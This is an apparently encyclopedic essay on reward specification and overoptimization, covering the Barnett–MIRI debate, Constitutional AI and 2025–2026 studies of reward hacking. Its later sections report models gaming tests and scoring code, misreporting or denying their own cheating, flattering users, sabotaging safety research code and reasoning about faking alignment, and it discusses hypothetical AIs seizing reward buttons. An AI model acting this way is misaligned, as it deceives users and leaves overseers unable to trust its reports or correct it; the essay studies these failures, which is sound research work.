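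To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On ordinary chatbot text, the larger model's scores were close to a normal distribution, and most of the other evidence also pointed to light tails. They then searched for strings of text with extreme scores, using a method designed to break chatbots' safeguards. The strings they found were so improbable, and their scores so modest, that using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13. A model could gain far more reward at the same divergence by choosing among its own better answers.

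So today's reward models may not be exposed to this catastrophe. But light-tailed errors don't explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves, since the true value should have kept rising if the errors were also independent of it. The most plausible explanation is that they aren't independent. A proxy's errors are not spread evenly over good and bad answers, and the feature that raises the score, such as length, may make the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues also thought the independence assumption is violated in practice, and found that their result did not hold under obvious ways of weakening it. They also noted that many quantities in the world are heavy-tailed, so future rewards from other sources could be too. A reward with an upper limit would avoid the problem of heavy tails.

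Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparison with ordinary behavior, on which the proxy correlates with the true reward, so the natural safeguard is to keep the system close to that behavior. But they showed that a KL penalty on the system's actions can fail to do this. A robot that turns left instead of right at one door has changed few of its actions, yet it may spend the rest of the day in a different room. They therefore proposed penalizing changes in how often the system visits each situation. Kwa and colleagues replied that measuring these changes by KL divergence would not fix the weakness they had found, because a visit to a situation where the proxy has an enormous error can be as rare as a single strange answer.

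### Does a system need a reward it cannot fool?

These results all concern a process that pushes toward whatever scores highest. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, argued that researchers should stop trying to build a reward that can survive such a process. Turner defined "robust grading" as trying to write an objective accurate enough for a very capable system to safely optimize directly, and called it "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

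Turner's main example is a system that should make diamonds. Suppose its designers train it to care about an evaluator's estimate of how many diamonds each plan will produce. If they succeed, it will care about high estimates rather than diamonds themselves. It will look for plans that mislead the evaluator, because a misleading plan can get a higher estimate than one that the evaluator judges correctly. Turner was 95% confident that any such evaluator would have errors that a superintelligent system could exploit in this way.

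A person who wants a fun evening may also compare a few plans and choose the one that seems best. But they want to have fun, and the high rating is a by-product, so they have no reason to search for a plan that would merely fool their own judgment. Turner proposed that designers try to produce systems that care about diamonds in this direct way, so that the evaluator would not need to withstand a search for its mistakes.

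This extends Turner's earlier point that reward shapes a system during training as a chisel shapes a statue, and does not have to resemble what it shapes. As evidence, Turner noted that the brain's reward circuitry helps form people's values, yet people do not generally aim to maximize that circuitry's activity.

The argument also bears on the encoding claim. Turner observed that researchers had failed to write a safe objective for human values, for making diamonds, or even for placing a single strawberry on a plate. If the complexity of the goal were the main obstacle, the strawberry should have been much easier. Turner concluded that the difficulty lies mostly in grading robustly, whatever the goal. This strongly supports the robustness claim for systems that search for the highest score, but Turner denied that useful systems have to work that way.

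Critics replied that the difficulty would come back in training. If a trainer mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards it, the system may come to value pictures of diamonds. A system that values shiny transparent rocks might fill the world with quartz. Both systems competently pursue the wrong thing without trying to fool anyone, and for the trainer the result is as bad as if they were. The conflict between designer and system has moved from the system's plans to the process that formed its values.

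Turner's position allows a reasonable answer to this. A trainer has to judge only the behavior that occurs during training, while a robust evaluator has to judge every plan a superintelligent system could imagine, which is a far larger set. Small differences in values may also be tolerable. Someone who loves candy but lacks one of the usual triggers for wanting it still loves candy. In the critics' examples, however, the system has learned to value the wrong object altogether, and Turner did not show how to prevent that. The essay deliberately offers no replacement scheme.

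Another reply is that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the system it oversees can't exploit its remaining errors. It could improve alongside the system and examine the reasoning behind each plan. Turner rejected the idea of an evaluator that improves with the system, because at every stage it would still have to judge correctly every plan the system could think of. Whether that is achievable depends on how the evaluator's ability to judge plans grows compared with the system's ability to think of them. The experiments with gold models don't settle this, since their proxies stayed fixed while the optimization increased.

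These results limit how much Turner's distinction can achieve. Turner's warning fits best-of-n sampling well, because that method searches directly for the highest score. But Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reinforcement learning, and Rafailov and colleagues found it in models trained without a separate evaluator. Nothing suggests that these language models were aiming at high scores. Their answers got worse because training kept strengthening whatever the flawed feedback favored, which is how Turner says reward works. Even if a system that cares about the right things would not need a reward that is accurate on every imaginable plan, its trainers would still need one that is accurate on the behavior training produces, or they would have to stop before the reward's errors made that behavior worse.

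## Did GPT-4 refute the early argument? The dispute of 2023 to 2025

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could discuss moral questions about as sensibly as most people and usually did what users meant rather than what they typed. Some readers concluded that MIRI had been wrong about how hard it would be to convey human values to a machine. That October, Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch made a careful case for this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares replied, and the argument continued into 2025, partly because the two sides never agreed on what Barnett had claimed.

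### Barnett's argument

The argument goes in five steps.

1. MIRI's writers thought it would be hard to specify a function that ranks outcomes much as people would. They also thought it would be hard to get an AI to care about maximizing that function.
2. They called the specifying part "value identification" or "value specification", and they named the complexity of human values as its central foreseeable difficulty.
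3. Anyone can ask GPT-4 which outcomes are good and which are bad, and its answers come close to those of an average person.
4. Programmers could therefore soon use such a model as an adequate "human value function" for some other system.
5. Specifying values thus looks easier than MIRI's writers said, and they should become more optimistic about alignment.

Step 4 depends on the difference between understanding human values and providing a function that people can use to evaluate outcomes. An AI that only understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, so people couldn't use it to evaluate outcomes, whereas GPT-4 answers when asked. For step 1, Barnett quoted Soares's remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited the 2017 cauldron talk, where Soares treated learning the right objective and maximizing it as separate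 tasks.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values, and he called the contrary reading a straw man. He did not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values or that anyone had completely solved value specification. In the comments he added that he had avoided arguing that alignment is easy, since getting a system to pursue a given objective remained unsolved. He concluded that MIRI's writers had once thought it hard both to specify human values and to make a system care about them, so they could not now describe the second as the only difficulty they had ever had in mind. He also offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI systems would soon tell valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as people do.

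### Preferences, predictions and a telephone

Yudkowsky answered that getting "a shape into the AI's preferences" is different from getting it into the part of the AI that makes predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He granted that a system has to represent human values before it can pursue them, but he compared this to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help a little with a project that fails for other reasons. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a person would give a thumbs-up. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because nobody has a dependable way to put anything into a system's preferences, and putting in something complicated is harder and more dangerous than putting in a single bit.

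A defender of this view argued that predictions might be so much easier to get right because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. A reasoning flaw that leads the AI to wrong conclusions in psychology will probably do the same in chemistry and economics, so training it to succeed at many things tends to remove the flaw. But indifference to human welfare doesn't make an AI any worse at predicting the motions of the planets. Soares had made a similar argument in 2017. A critic replied that the difference comes from how developers train the system. If half its training consists of examples in which it must do the right thing, training will penalize bad behavior as much as false beliefs.

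The defender answered with the example of a system that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that pleasing its programmers is the best way to do it. Such a system behaves perfectly during training, so it never gets a lower reward for having that goal. This example, the purest form of the motivation claim, shows that good behavior in training can't rule out a bad goal, but not how often training would produce one.

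A participant had condensed Barnett's case into a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what is good. Bensinger replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good is also short, as is one that phones a moral philosopher or Paul Christiano. Presumably nobody thinks the telephone solves part of the alignment problem, so he argued that GPT-4 is major good news only if someone can describe a specific way to use it.

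Other participants thought the comparison was unfair to language models. A stranger on the phone lacks the context of the decision, thinks slowly, and can't be consulted about everything a system does, while a model built into the system has none of these limitations. One participant proposed making an AI reason in ordinary text that people can read, which was the kind of application Bensinger wanted. These replies show that GPT-4 is a better adviser than a stranger, but they leave open whether a more capable system could mislead it, as it could mislead a stranger.

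Soares gave the most informative of the three answers, though he said he could barely make out what Barnett was arguing. He wrote that the hard part of specifying values is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and that working out how to help a friend in labor when the car won't run was never the hard part. Answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does, he argued, won't single out those concepts. He didn't think ordinary people could do it directly either, but he thought careful people could do it indirectly, as Yudkowsky had tried to in 2004 by proposing that a machine work out what humanity would want if humanity knew more. Soares warned that pointing a superintelligence at a language model's representation of a human would probably go much worse than pointing it at a careful human, because small flaws in how the model represents human reflection would compound.

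He also estimated that choosing something worth optimizing made up less than 20% of the alignment problem, and that the "lion's share" was pointing a powerful system at anything at all. He explained that he had often told audiences that values are fragile because that is the first step most people need. But his own guess was that indirection is the right response to the worry that describing goodness is an immense task.

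This is a larger concession to Barnett than its tone suggests. If indirection works, the length of a full description of human values is not the main obstacle. But it also shifts the question from whether a function gives the right answers to whether those answers stay right under strong optimization, which Barnett had not tested. Barnett replied that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at this too, and asked for a task that people could do but models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on data up to 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it proposed something like Yudkowsky's answer. He admitted that this tested the relevant ability only tangentially.

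### What the cauldron was for

Barnett had read Soares's example of an enchanted broom, which floods a workshop to be surer that a cauldron is full, as a picture of how an AI would behave. Soares had called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction. Bensinger, who had worked on the write-ups that used the example, remembered it as an illustration of an unsolved problem. "Fill a bucket of water" sounds trivial, yet nobody could formally describe an optimizer that predictably does so without serious side effects. The hope was that someone would find this annoying and work out the missing mathematics. Bensinger wrote that it had not occurred to him that anyone would check whether a real neural network could fill a bucket, any more than he would have checked whether older robots could. Because of the confusion, he now leaned toward a harder example, in which an AI has to copy a strawberry.

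A critic found this too convenient. MIRI had maintained that nobody knew how to get a general-purpose AI to do a bounded, everyday task without it trying to take over the world. GPT-4 was roughly a general-purpose AI, and it did such tasks with no sign of trying to take over. The critic thought MIRI had gone wrong by assuming that any such AI would search for whatever action had the highest expected score.

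The talk supports parts of both accounts. Its mathematics is about an idealized maximizer, which fits Bensinger's memory. But the first difficulty Soares listed was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about, and an audience could reasonably hear that as a forecast. GPT-4 does not contradict the theory of maximizers, but it shows that a useful and fairly general system need not be a maximizer, which makes the theory a poorer guide to such systems.

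### Does the complexity still matter?

In early 2024, answering a reader of the wishes essay, Yudkowsky suggested that the information needed in a system's preferences might come to a few tens of thousands of bits. He used 13,333 as a stand-in and wrote that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would be "approximately the same problem". The essay did not claim that entering the bits is difficult. Its argument was consistent with people entering them by answering 13,333 yes-or-no questions.

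The quantity is modest by that standard. People taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by making 900 choices in less than an hour, so 13,333 answers would take about 15 hours at the same pace. The rankings behind InstructGPT contained up to 610,000 bits. If the bits only have to reach the training data, developers can already supply enough. The disagreement is about whether that information ends up in the system's goals.

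A later exchange beneath the essay examined how complexity could make that harder. One participant argued that training could produce a range of goals and that complicated ones are the least likely to arise by chance, so an AI is unlikely to have human values unless someone skillfully steers it toward them. Another replied that complexity then adds almost nothing to the argument. If a goal takes N bits to describe, a random draw would find it about once in 2ᴺ tries. At 100 bits the chance is already about one in 10³⁰, and raising the figure to 13,333 bits makes no practical difference. This agrees with Yudkowsky's remark that the exact number hardly matters, but it also means that the argument would hold for quite simple goals. The argument depends on the premise that nobody knows how to steer an AI, which is part of the motivation claim.

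Barnett's side argued that the relevant complexity had become small, because a short program can pick human values out of a model that already contains them. Barnett agreed that a one-line program that calls GPT was a fair summary of his point. A more cautious commenter agreed that complexity should be measured relative to what the system already knows, but asked what the simplest goal is that would still do well in training. "Do what the raters will approve" could be simpler than "do what is good", and the two earn nearly the same reward.

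Language models also changed the expected order of events. Bensinger's 2013 essay had assumed that programmers must fix a machine's goals before it understands human values. One commenter described this as an old paradox: an AI has to understand people before it can care about them, but an AI able to understand them would already be dangerous. Language models reached a fair understanding of human values while they were still too weak to be lethal, so developers can now use that understanding as a target for training. A model might still meet that target by deception, or by imitating human values without caring about them. But this is a real change from the situation the early texts described, even if no one believed that a superintelligence would be ignorant of human values.

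### Whose judgments count as human values

Another commenter thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". On this reading, Barnett meant whatever people say when asked what they value or what they would do, while MIRI meant the result of an idealized process in which people learn more, argue and reflect. GPT-4 can report ordinary judgments, as almost anyone can. Producing the idealized values would take original moral thought, which the commenter considered about as hard as original science and well beyond GPT-4.

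Barnett accepted the distinction but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. He noted that MIRI itself advised building a limited "task" AI first, such as one that cures cancer without killing patients, and that Yudkowsky's articles on Arbital had called even this "insanely difficult". For such a task, the system mainly has to know how to apply ordinary judgment.

The early texts support both sides of the dispute. In the wishes essay, Yudkowsky wrote of "all the judgments you would make" about a mother in a fire, which are ordinary judgments. *Magical Categories* is about questions nobody has faced yet, and people would need what he called full-fledged moral arguments to answer them. GPT-4's performance bears directly on the ordinary judgments but only slightly on the new questions.

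### Two claims in one definition

The most important ambiguity is in Barnett's definition of value identification. He described it as specifying a function that reflects human values "with high fidelity", and in the same sentence as specifying one "that can be optimized safely", treating the two as equivalent. The first description corresponds to the encoding claim and the second to the robustness claim, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

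Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan in 10,000 fools a language model into giving it the top score, and that the model judges all the others exactly as a thoughtful person would. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen plans has only about a one in ten chance of including a plan that fools the model, so the model would probably pass as a high-fidelity scoring function. But a system that picks the highest-scoring of a million plans has about 100 that fool the model to choose from, and it will pick one of them unless honest plans also get the top score.

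GPT-4's moral competence is therefore strong evidence against the encoding claim as it applies to ordinary cases. Soares's value learner might have been slow to query whether people need brains, but training on a large part of what people have written makes that query unnecessary. The same competence provides almost no evidence about robustness, because conversation puts little optimization pressure on the judge. Barnett named edge instantiation, the tendency of the best-scoring solution to be a weird extreme, as another big difficulty that MIRI had foreseen, but his argument that GPT-4 is progress does not address it. In the comments he accepted that a human-level specification of values might produce strange failures when "optimized to the extreme", and that superintelligence would need better methods of oversight.

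He did think the approach had better than even odds of working for human-level systems, with a language model as the reward and a separate method for making the system pursue it. One reader asked what would happen if the trained system came across a paper containing an adversarial text that the reward model wrongly scores as excellent. A system that aims at honest and harmless answers would ignore the text, but one that aims at whatever the reward model would score highly would start to produce it, even after training had ended.

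Both sides overstated their case about the history. Barnett was right that MIRI's writers had presented specification as a hard problem in its own right. They gave it a section of their research agenda, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying categories such as "good" that no training data could fully define. That is hard to reconcile with his later statement that MIRI was talking about preferences "in every instance". But the same writers had said from the start that understanding would not be enough, and in 2004 Yudkowsky ranked choosing good values as easier than building a goal framework that doesn't destroy humanity. They had also made the robustness claim all along, and GPT-4 did not refute it.

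### The preface of May 2024

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to the wishes essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to find human values hard to understand or predict. He wrote that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and that he would have used an AI if his subject had been what AIs can't do. The essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters within a larger argument about what a superintelligence must be made to want.

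Reviewers of Barnett's post rejected this reading of the essay. One called it implausible to deny that the essay was a parable about AI. According to this reviewer, people in the field thought in 2007 that only a superintelligence could put approximate human values into a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone first, but by 2023 a language model had done it safely. The reviewer described the reaction to Barnett as defensive and suggested that people in middle age easily forget their earlier beliefs. Another reviewer objected to reducing a "glorious parable about AI and genies" to a remark about algorithmic complexity, and argued that someone who read the essay in 2024 knows its contents better than someone who remembers it from 2008.

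The reviewers are right about the essay's subject, at least loosely, since it sorts genies by how safe they are, ends with advice about the only safe kind, and appeared among Yudkowsky's many writings on AI. The preface, though, describes the argument correctly, because the story doesn't depend on the pump misunderstanding anyone, and the essay's conclusion is that a genie must share the values that led you to make the wish.

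Barnett replied beneath the essay that he had never held the view the preface attacked. He argued that a reliable function for scoring outcomes would turn the hard task of making an AI care about something complicated into the easier task of making it care about "that particular function". Yudkowsky responded that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist physically. If it is a person pressing a button, he argued, an AI that investigates what really controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Yudkowsky had moved from what the AI wants to how the score can be corrupted, which is the robustness claim. He also rejected Barnett's use of the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment, calling them later inventions that did not fit his essay.

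Barnett was more optimistic about supervision. He argued that checking work is usually easier than producing it, and that people can use AI tools that have no goals of their own to help them check. In separate writing, he proposed that people align a system slightly smarter than themselves and use it to align the next one. Experiments give this proposal limited support. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that passing supervision up a chain of progressively larger models helped with chess puzzles but not with training reward models.

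A year after the original post, Barnett restated his main idea and admitted that his careless wording had invited the misreading. Around 2015, he wrote, people who theorized about AI safety commonly expected developers to give a general AI a specific, subtly wrong goal that it would pursue to its logical extreme. He argued that current language models instead "usually follow and execute user instructions" as the user intended. This version is clearer and easier to defend, since it concerns behavior anyone can observe. It is also narrower, because it covers only current models and leaves open what heavier optimization would do to later ones.

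### Why a model might learn the right thing

John Wentworth's "Alignment by Default" (2020) had suggested how a system could come to have good values almost by accident. Wentworth hypothesized that the world contains natural abstractions, which are concepts such as "tree" that very different minds will all form because they help predict so much else. If human values are one of these, a system trained only to predict its data will have the concept before anyone rewards it. People's ratings are a flawed proxy for their values, but a system trained on a moderate number of them may settle on "what people value" because that is the closest match among the concepts it already has. With far more ratings, it could also learn the raters' mistakes and score higher by copying them. The proposal thus answers the encoding problem but remains vulnerable to overoptimization. Wentworth gave this route to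 alignment only about a 10% chance of working.

In "AI is easy to control" (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were much more confident, putting the risk of an AI takeover at around 1%. They argued that values can't be very complex, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children pick them up within a few years. They concluded that a model should learn them early, before it is capable of anything dangerous. They also stressed that developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a network, which no parent or government can do with a brain.

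The argument from children is good evidence about ordinary judgments. It is weaker evidence about what a learner needs to start with, since children are born with human feelings and a brain built for living among people. Participants in the Barnett dispute had the same exchange about inspection. One called AI systems "white boxes" because we can inspect their internals, and another answered that reading billions of numbers is not the same as understanding them.

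Zack Davis turned the disagreement into a series of comic dialogues between Simplicia, a cautious optimist, and the gloomy Doomimir. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), Simplicia shows Doomimir a conversation in which GPT-4 accepts being shut down. Doomimir compares the model to a captured alien who has learned to act in a play, and whose obedient lines are no evidence of what she will do after the show. A commenter objected that this comparison tacitly assumes a hidden agent with goals of its own, separate from the characters the model plays.

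Simplicia's best evidence is a small network that researchers trained on 80% of the addition problems modulo 59, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 such problems, so the training data left about 696 unanswered. A network could answer them in 59⁶⁹⁶ different ways, but this one gave the correct answers. Yudkowsky had counted the concepts that fit a set of smiling faces to suggest how easily a learner could go wrong. This case shows that such counts predict little about what a network will learn. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the sequel, Simplicia adds that researchers know how the network does it. It places the numbers on a circle and uses trigonometry to add them.

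Doomimir has a strong reply on robustness, which is that people can't train a superintelligence by having humans label good plans, because a capable enough planner will work out how to hack the labeler. If the labeler is a language model, the planner "figures out how to hack the LLM" instead. Simplicia asks whether anyone needs a planner that powerful, when large numbers of cheap, clever systems that stay in character might be enough. This may be the most practical form of the optimistic case, since it relies on limiting optimization rather than on finding a reward that withstands any amount of it. Doomimir responds that whoever relies on such systems has already handed them control, so everything depends on how their obedience generalizes.

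### Values written in ordinary language

A working counterpart to Barnett's function already existed when he wrote. In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes a method for training a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. People supply a short list of principles in plain English, and a language model uses them to judge the answers.

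In the first stage of training, the model answers a provocative request, criticizes its answer using a principle drawn at random from the list, and rewrites it. Developers then train it to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, a model reads a request, two possible answers and a principle, and chooses the answer that fits the principle better. If it assigns 80% probability to answer A and 20% to answer B, developers train a reward model on those probabilities instead of a human comparison. The rest is ordinary RLHF, and developers still use human comparisons to train the assistant to be helpful.

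This is close to calling a language model and asking it what is good. On 438 test questions about which of two answers was more helpful, honest or harmless, large models that reasoned step by step approached the accuracy of reward models trained on human comparisons. A few sentences of English had conveyed a good deal of what people mean by harm. But although the judge model understood the principles, its scores became unreliable when the assistant was trained against them for too long. The assistant became overly harsh, or reassured users that they were valid, valued and cared for, whatever the request. Bai and colleagues recognized this as Goodhart's law and countered it by rewriting some principles and making the model's judgments less extreme.

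In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its model Claude, at more than 20,000 words. It mostly explains reasons and leaves Claude to weigh individual cases, but it absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone build biological weapons. Claude uses the document to produce training data and to rank possible answers. Even at ten bits a word, the text comes to about 200,000 bits, well inside the range Yudkowsky had named two years before. It can be that short because it relies on how much Claude has already learned. Anthropic asks Claude to take words like "good" and "ethical" in their normal sense, whatever that turns out to involve, instead of defining them. Anthropic also hopes Claude will be good by the standards humanity's moral traditions would reach as they grow. This is the kind of short pointer Yudkowsky wanted in 2004, and it covers idealized values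 as well as ordinary ones.

Anthropic has described at length the values it wants Claude to have, but it does not assume that training will instill them. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight even over its broader ethical judgment, because training is imperfect and could leave a model with mistaken values that neither it nor anyone else has noticed.

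### The specification trap

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) raises a philosophical objection to all these methods. It argues that three problems together prevent any fixed statement of values, whether a reward function, a learned reward model or a constitution, from keeping an AI aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous. First, facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, since the same choice might express a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding. Second, human values conflict and have no common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, so no single ranking can represent them. Third, an AI changes the world it operates in, so the words people used to state their values come to mean something different.

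Spizzirri also argues that the usual remedy for each problem relies on something that another problem rules out. For example, developers can give a system several objectives instead of one, but the system still has to weigh them against each other to choose an action. The instruction "be helpful and harmless" doesn't specify how to do that when the two conflict. As an example of shifting meaning, Spizzirri describes an assistant trained to obtain consent. Because trusting users are easier to assist, it becomes part of their lives and wins their trust. They then approve things they would otherwise have refused, so explicit approval no longer coincides with free choice as it once did.

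This revives the encoding claim in a form that better data can't answer, but it may prove too much, because the same difficulties apply to people. People can't derive values from facts either, they have no common scale for liberty and mercy, and their actions also change the world they live in. They manage, imperfectly, by judging cases as they arise. A model whose constitution leaves conflicts to judgment has to do the same, so the objection counts against this approach only if models are worse at it than people, which is an empirical question. The consent example fits the robustness claim at least as well as it fits the encoding claim. The concept of manipulation is much older than language models, and approval was a good proxy for free choice until a system became skilled at obtaining it.

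Spizzirri makes the thesis more plausible by limiting the trap to specifications that stop changing in response to the process they govern. Spizzirri also accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. Anthropic calls its constitution a work in progress and expects to revise it, so the document is not fixed in this sense. But a model trained on one version keeps acting on what it learned from that version until someone retrains it.

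## Models that cheat on tasks they understand, 2025 and 2026

From late 2024, AI companies added automatic rewards to the human feedback they had used to train InstructGPT and its successors. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final answer and score it. A typical reward is 1 if a program passes all its unit tests (short automatic checks that code gives the right output) and 0 if it doesn't. This training helped produce reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and then agents that work on software for hours at a time.

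Automatic checks seemed to avoid overoptimization because they don't use a reward model, whose errors a system can exploit. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave this reason in January 2025 when it described how it had trained its R1 models, saying that a learned reward might suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. The goals being checked are also far simpler than human values; most programmers could say in a sentence what a sorting function should do, for example.

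Unit tests cover only some cases. A function that sorts only the ten lists in its tests gets the same score as one that sorts every list. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), makes the same point about mathematics, where checking only the final answer can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. The survey's "proxy compression hypothesis" combines the encoding and robustness claims, and implies that unit tests and reward models share this weakness. It holds that developers compress a many-sided aim into one number, and training then pushes the model toward behavior that gets the same score as what they wanted.

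### Flattery in GPT-4o

Human feedback also continued to cause problems. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a longer explanation on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

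The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

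OpenAI already knew that flattery was bad and had told models to avoid it in its published rules for their behavior. A thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong, so the ratings were a reasonable proxy that did harm when they gained more influence over training. This fits the robustness claim, although OpenAI described what it thought had happened and did not report an experiment that isolated the cause. Encoding is also part of the problem, because a click records whether an answer pleased someone at that moment. Even a perfect record of clicks would not show what the same person would think of the advice a month later.

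MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an odder case, which has almost nothing to do with human values. It retells OpenAI's explanation of why several of its models kept mentioning goblins. A reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures, so a model trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained further models on that model's answers, and they picked up the habit too.

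### What the models said about their cheating

METR, which measures how well AI agents perform long tasks, found cheating that looked deliberate in models from several developers. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that agents exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task set-up, and got scores that no honest solution could have reached. OpenAI's o3 did this in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broad set of mostly software tasks, but in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of machine learning research tasks. METR thought the likely reason was that the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks, which may have made flaws easier to find.

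METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating strategies was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time. METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted, since they showed awareness that their behavior went against it and disavowed cheating when asked.

Clearer instructions should reduce cheating if models cheat because they misunderstand the task. Alongside METR's findings, MIRI's report describes a task on which a model cheated 80% of the time with the original instructions and 95% of the time when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. Instructions were more effective in a larger study, *Every Model Cheats*, in which Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only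 26.1% honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

That large reduction suggests that many models had acted as if an unstated rule didn't exist. But unclear wishes can't explain why eight models still passed some tasks by cheating after reading an explicit ban, or why a warning increased cheating in four models.

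Not all models disavow their cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their conduct after cybersecurity tests in which they had attempted to cheat. The models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some said the behavior was allowed, which AISI thought might reflect a misunderstanding. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR asked one model about a user's intentions, while AISI asked several models about their own conduct. But AISI's result means we can't safely assume that every model that cheats knows it is cheating or will admit it.

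### From cheating to wider misbehavior

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues, at Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat, either through additional training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in other ways that no check had rewarded.

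When the researchers asked the model to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about pretending to be aligned. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals. Ordinary RLHF on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

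Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model then cheated in over 99% of attempts, but its wider misbehavior was 75% to 90% lower than without the message. The reward was the same either way, so the difference must have come from what the model learned cheating meant. A plausible explanation is that models learn from human text to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding a model for cheating moves it toward that character, and that permission weakens the association.

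Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with an openly available model, Llama 3.3, on 103 programming problems. Misbehavior increased only in runs where the model learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting reduced misbehavior in cheating models to about the level of models that had never cheated. Another replication they cite found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so its effect may depend on the model.

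They also tried giving the model the same message in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, for example because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. These runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating runs without the documents. The model's stated view of cheating therefore did little to predict how training would change it. Soares and Bensinger had long argued that a system can understand a norm without being motivated to follow it, and this experiment similarly found that a model can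 endorse a view without generalizing from it.

The experiment is less useful as evidence about good proxies, because the researchers had made the tests incorrect. Only a program that cheated could pass, so the fault in the reward was easy for an optimizer to find.

### Cheating rates at the end of 2026

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates that can be compared across many models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests each of 20 models on 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

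| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are quite uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, and it doesn't follow ability. Some of the most capable models cheat least, which is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the robustness claim that says better optimizers must exploit their rewards more.

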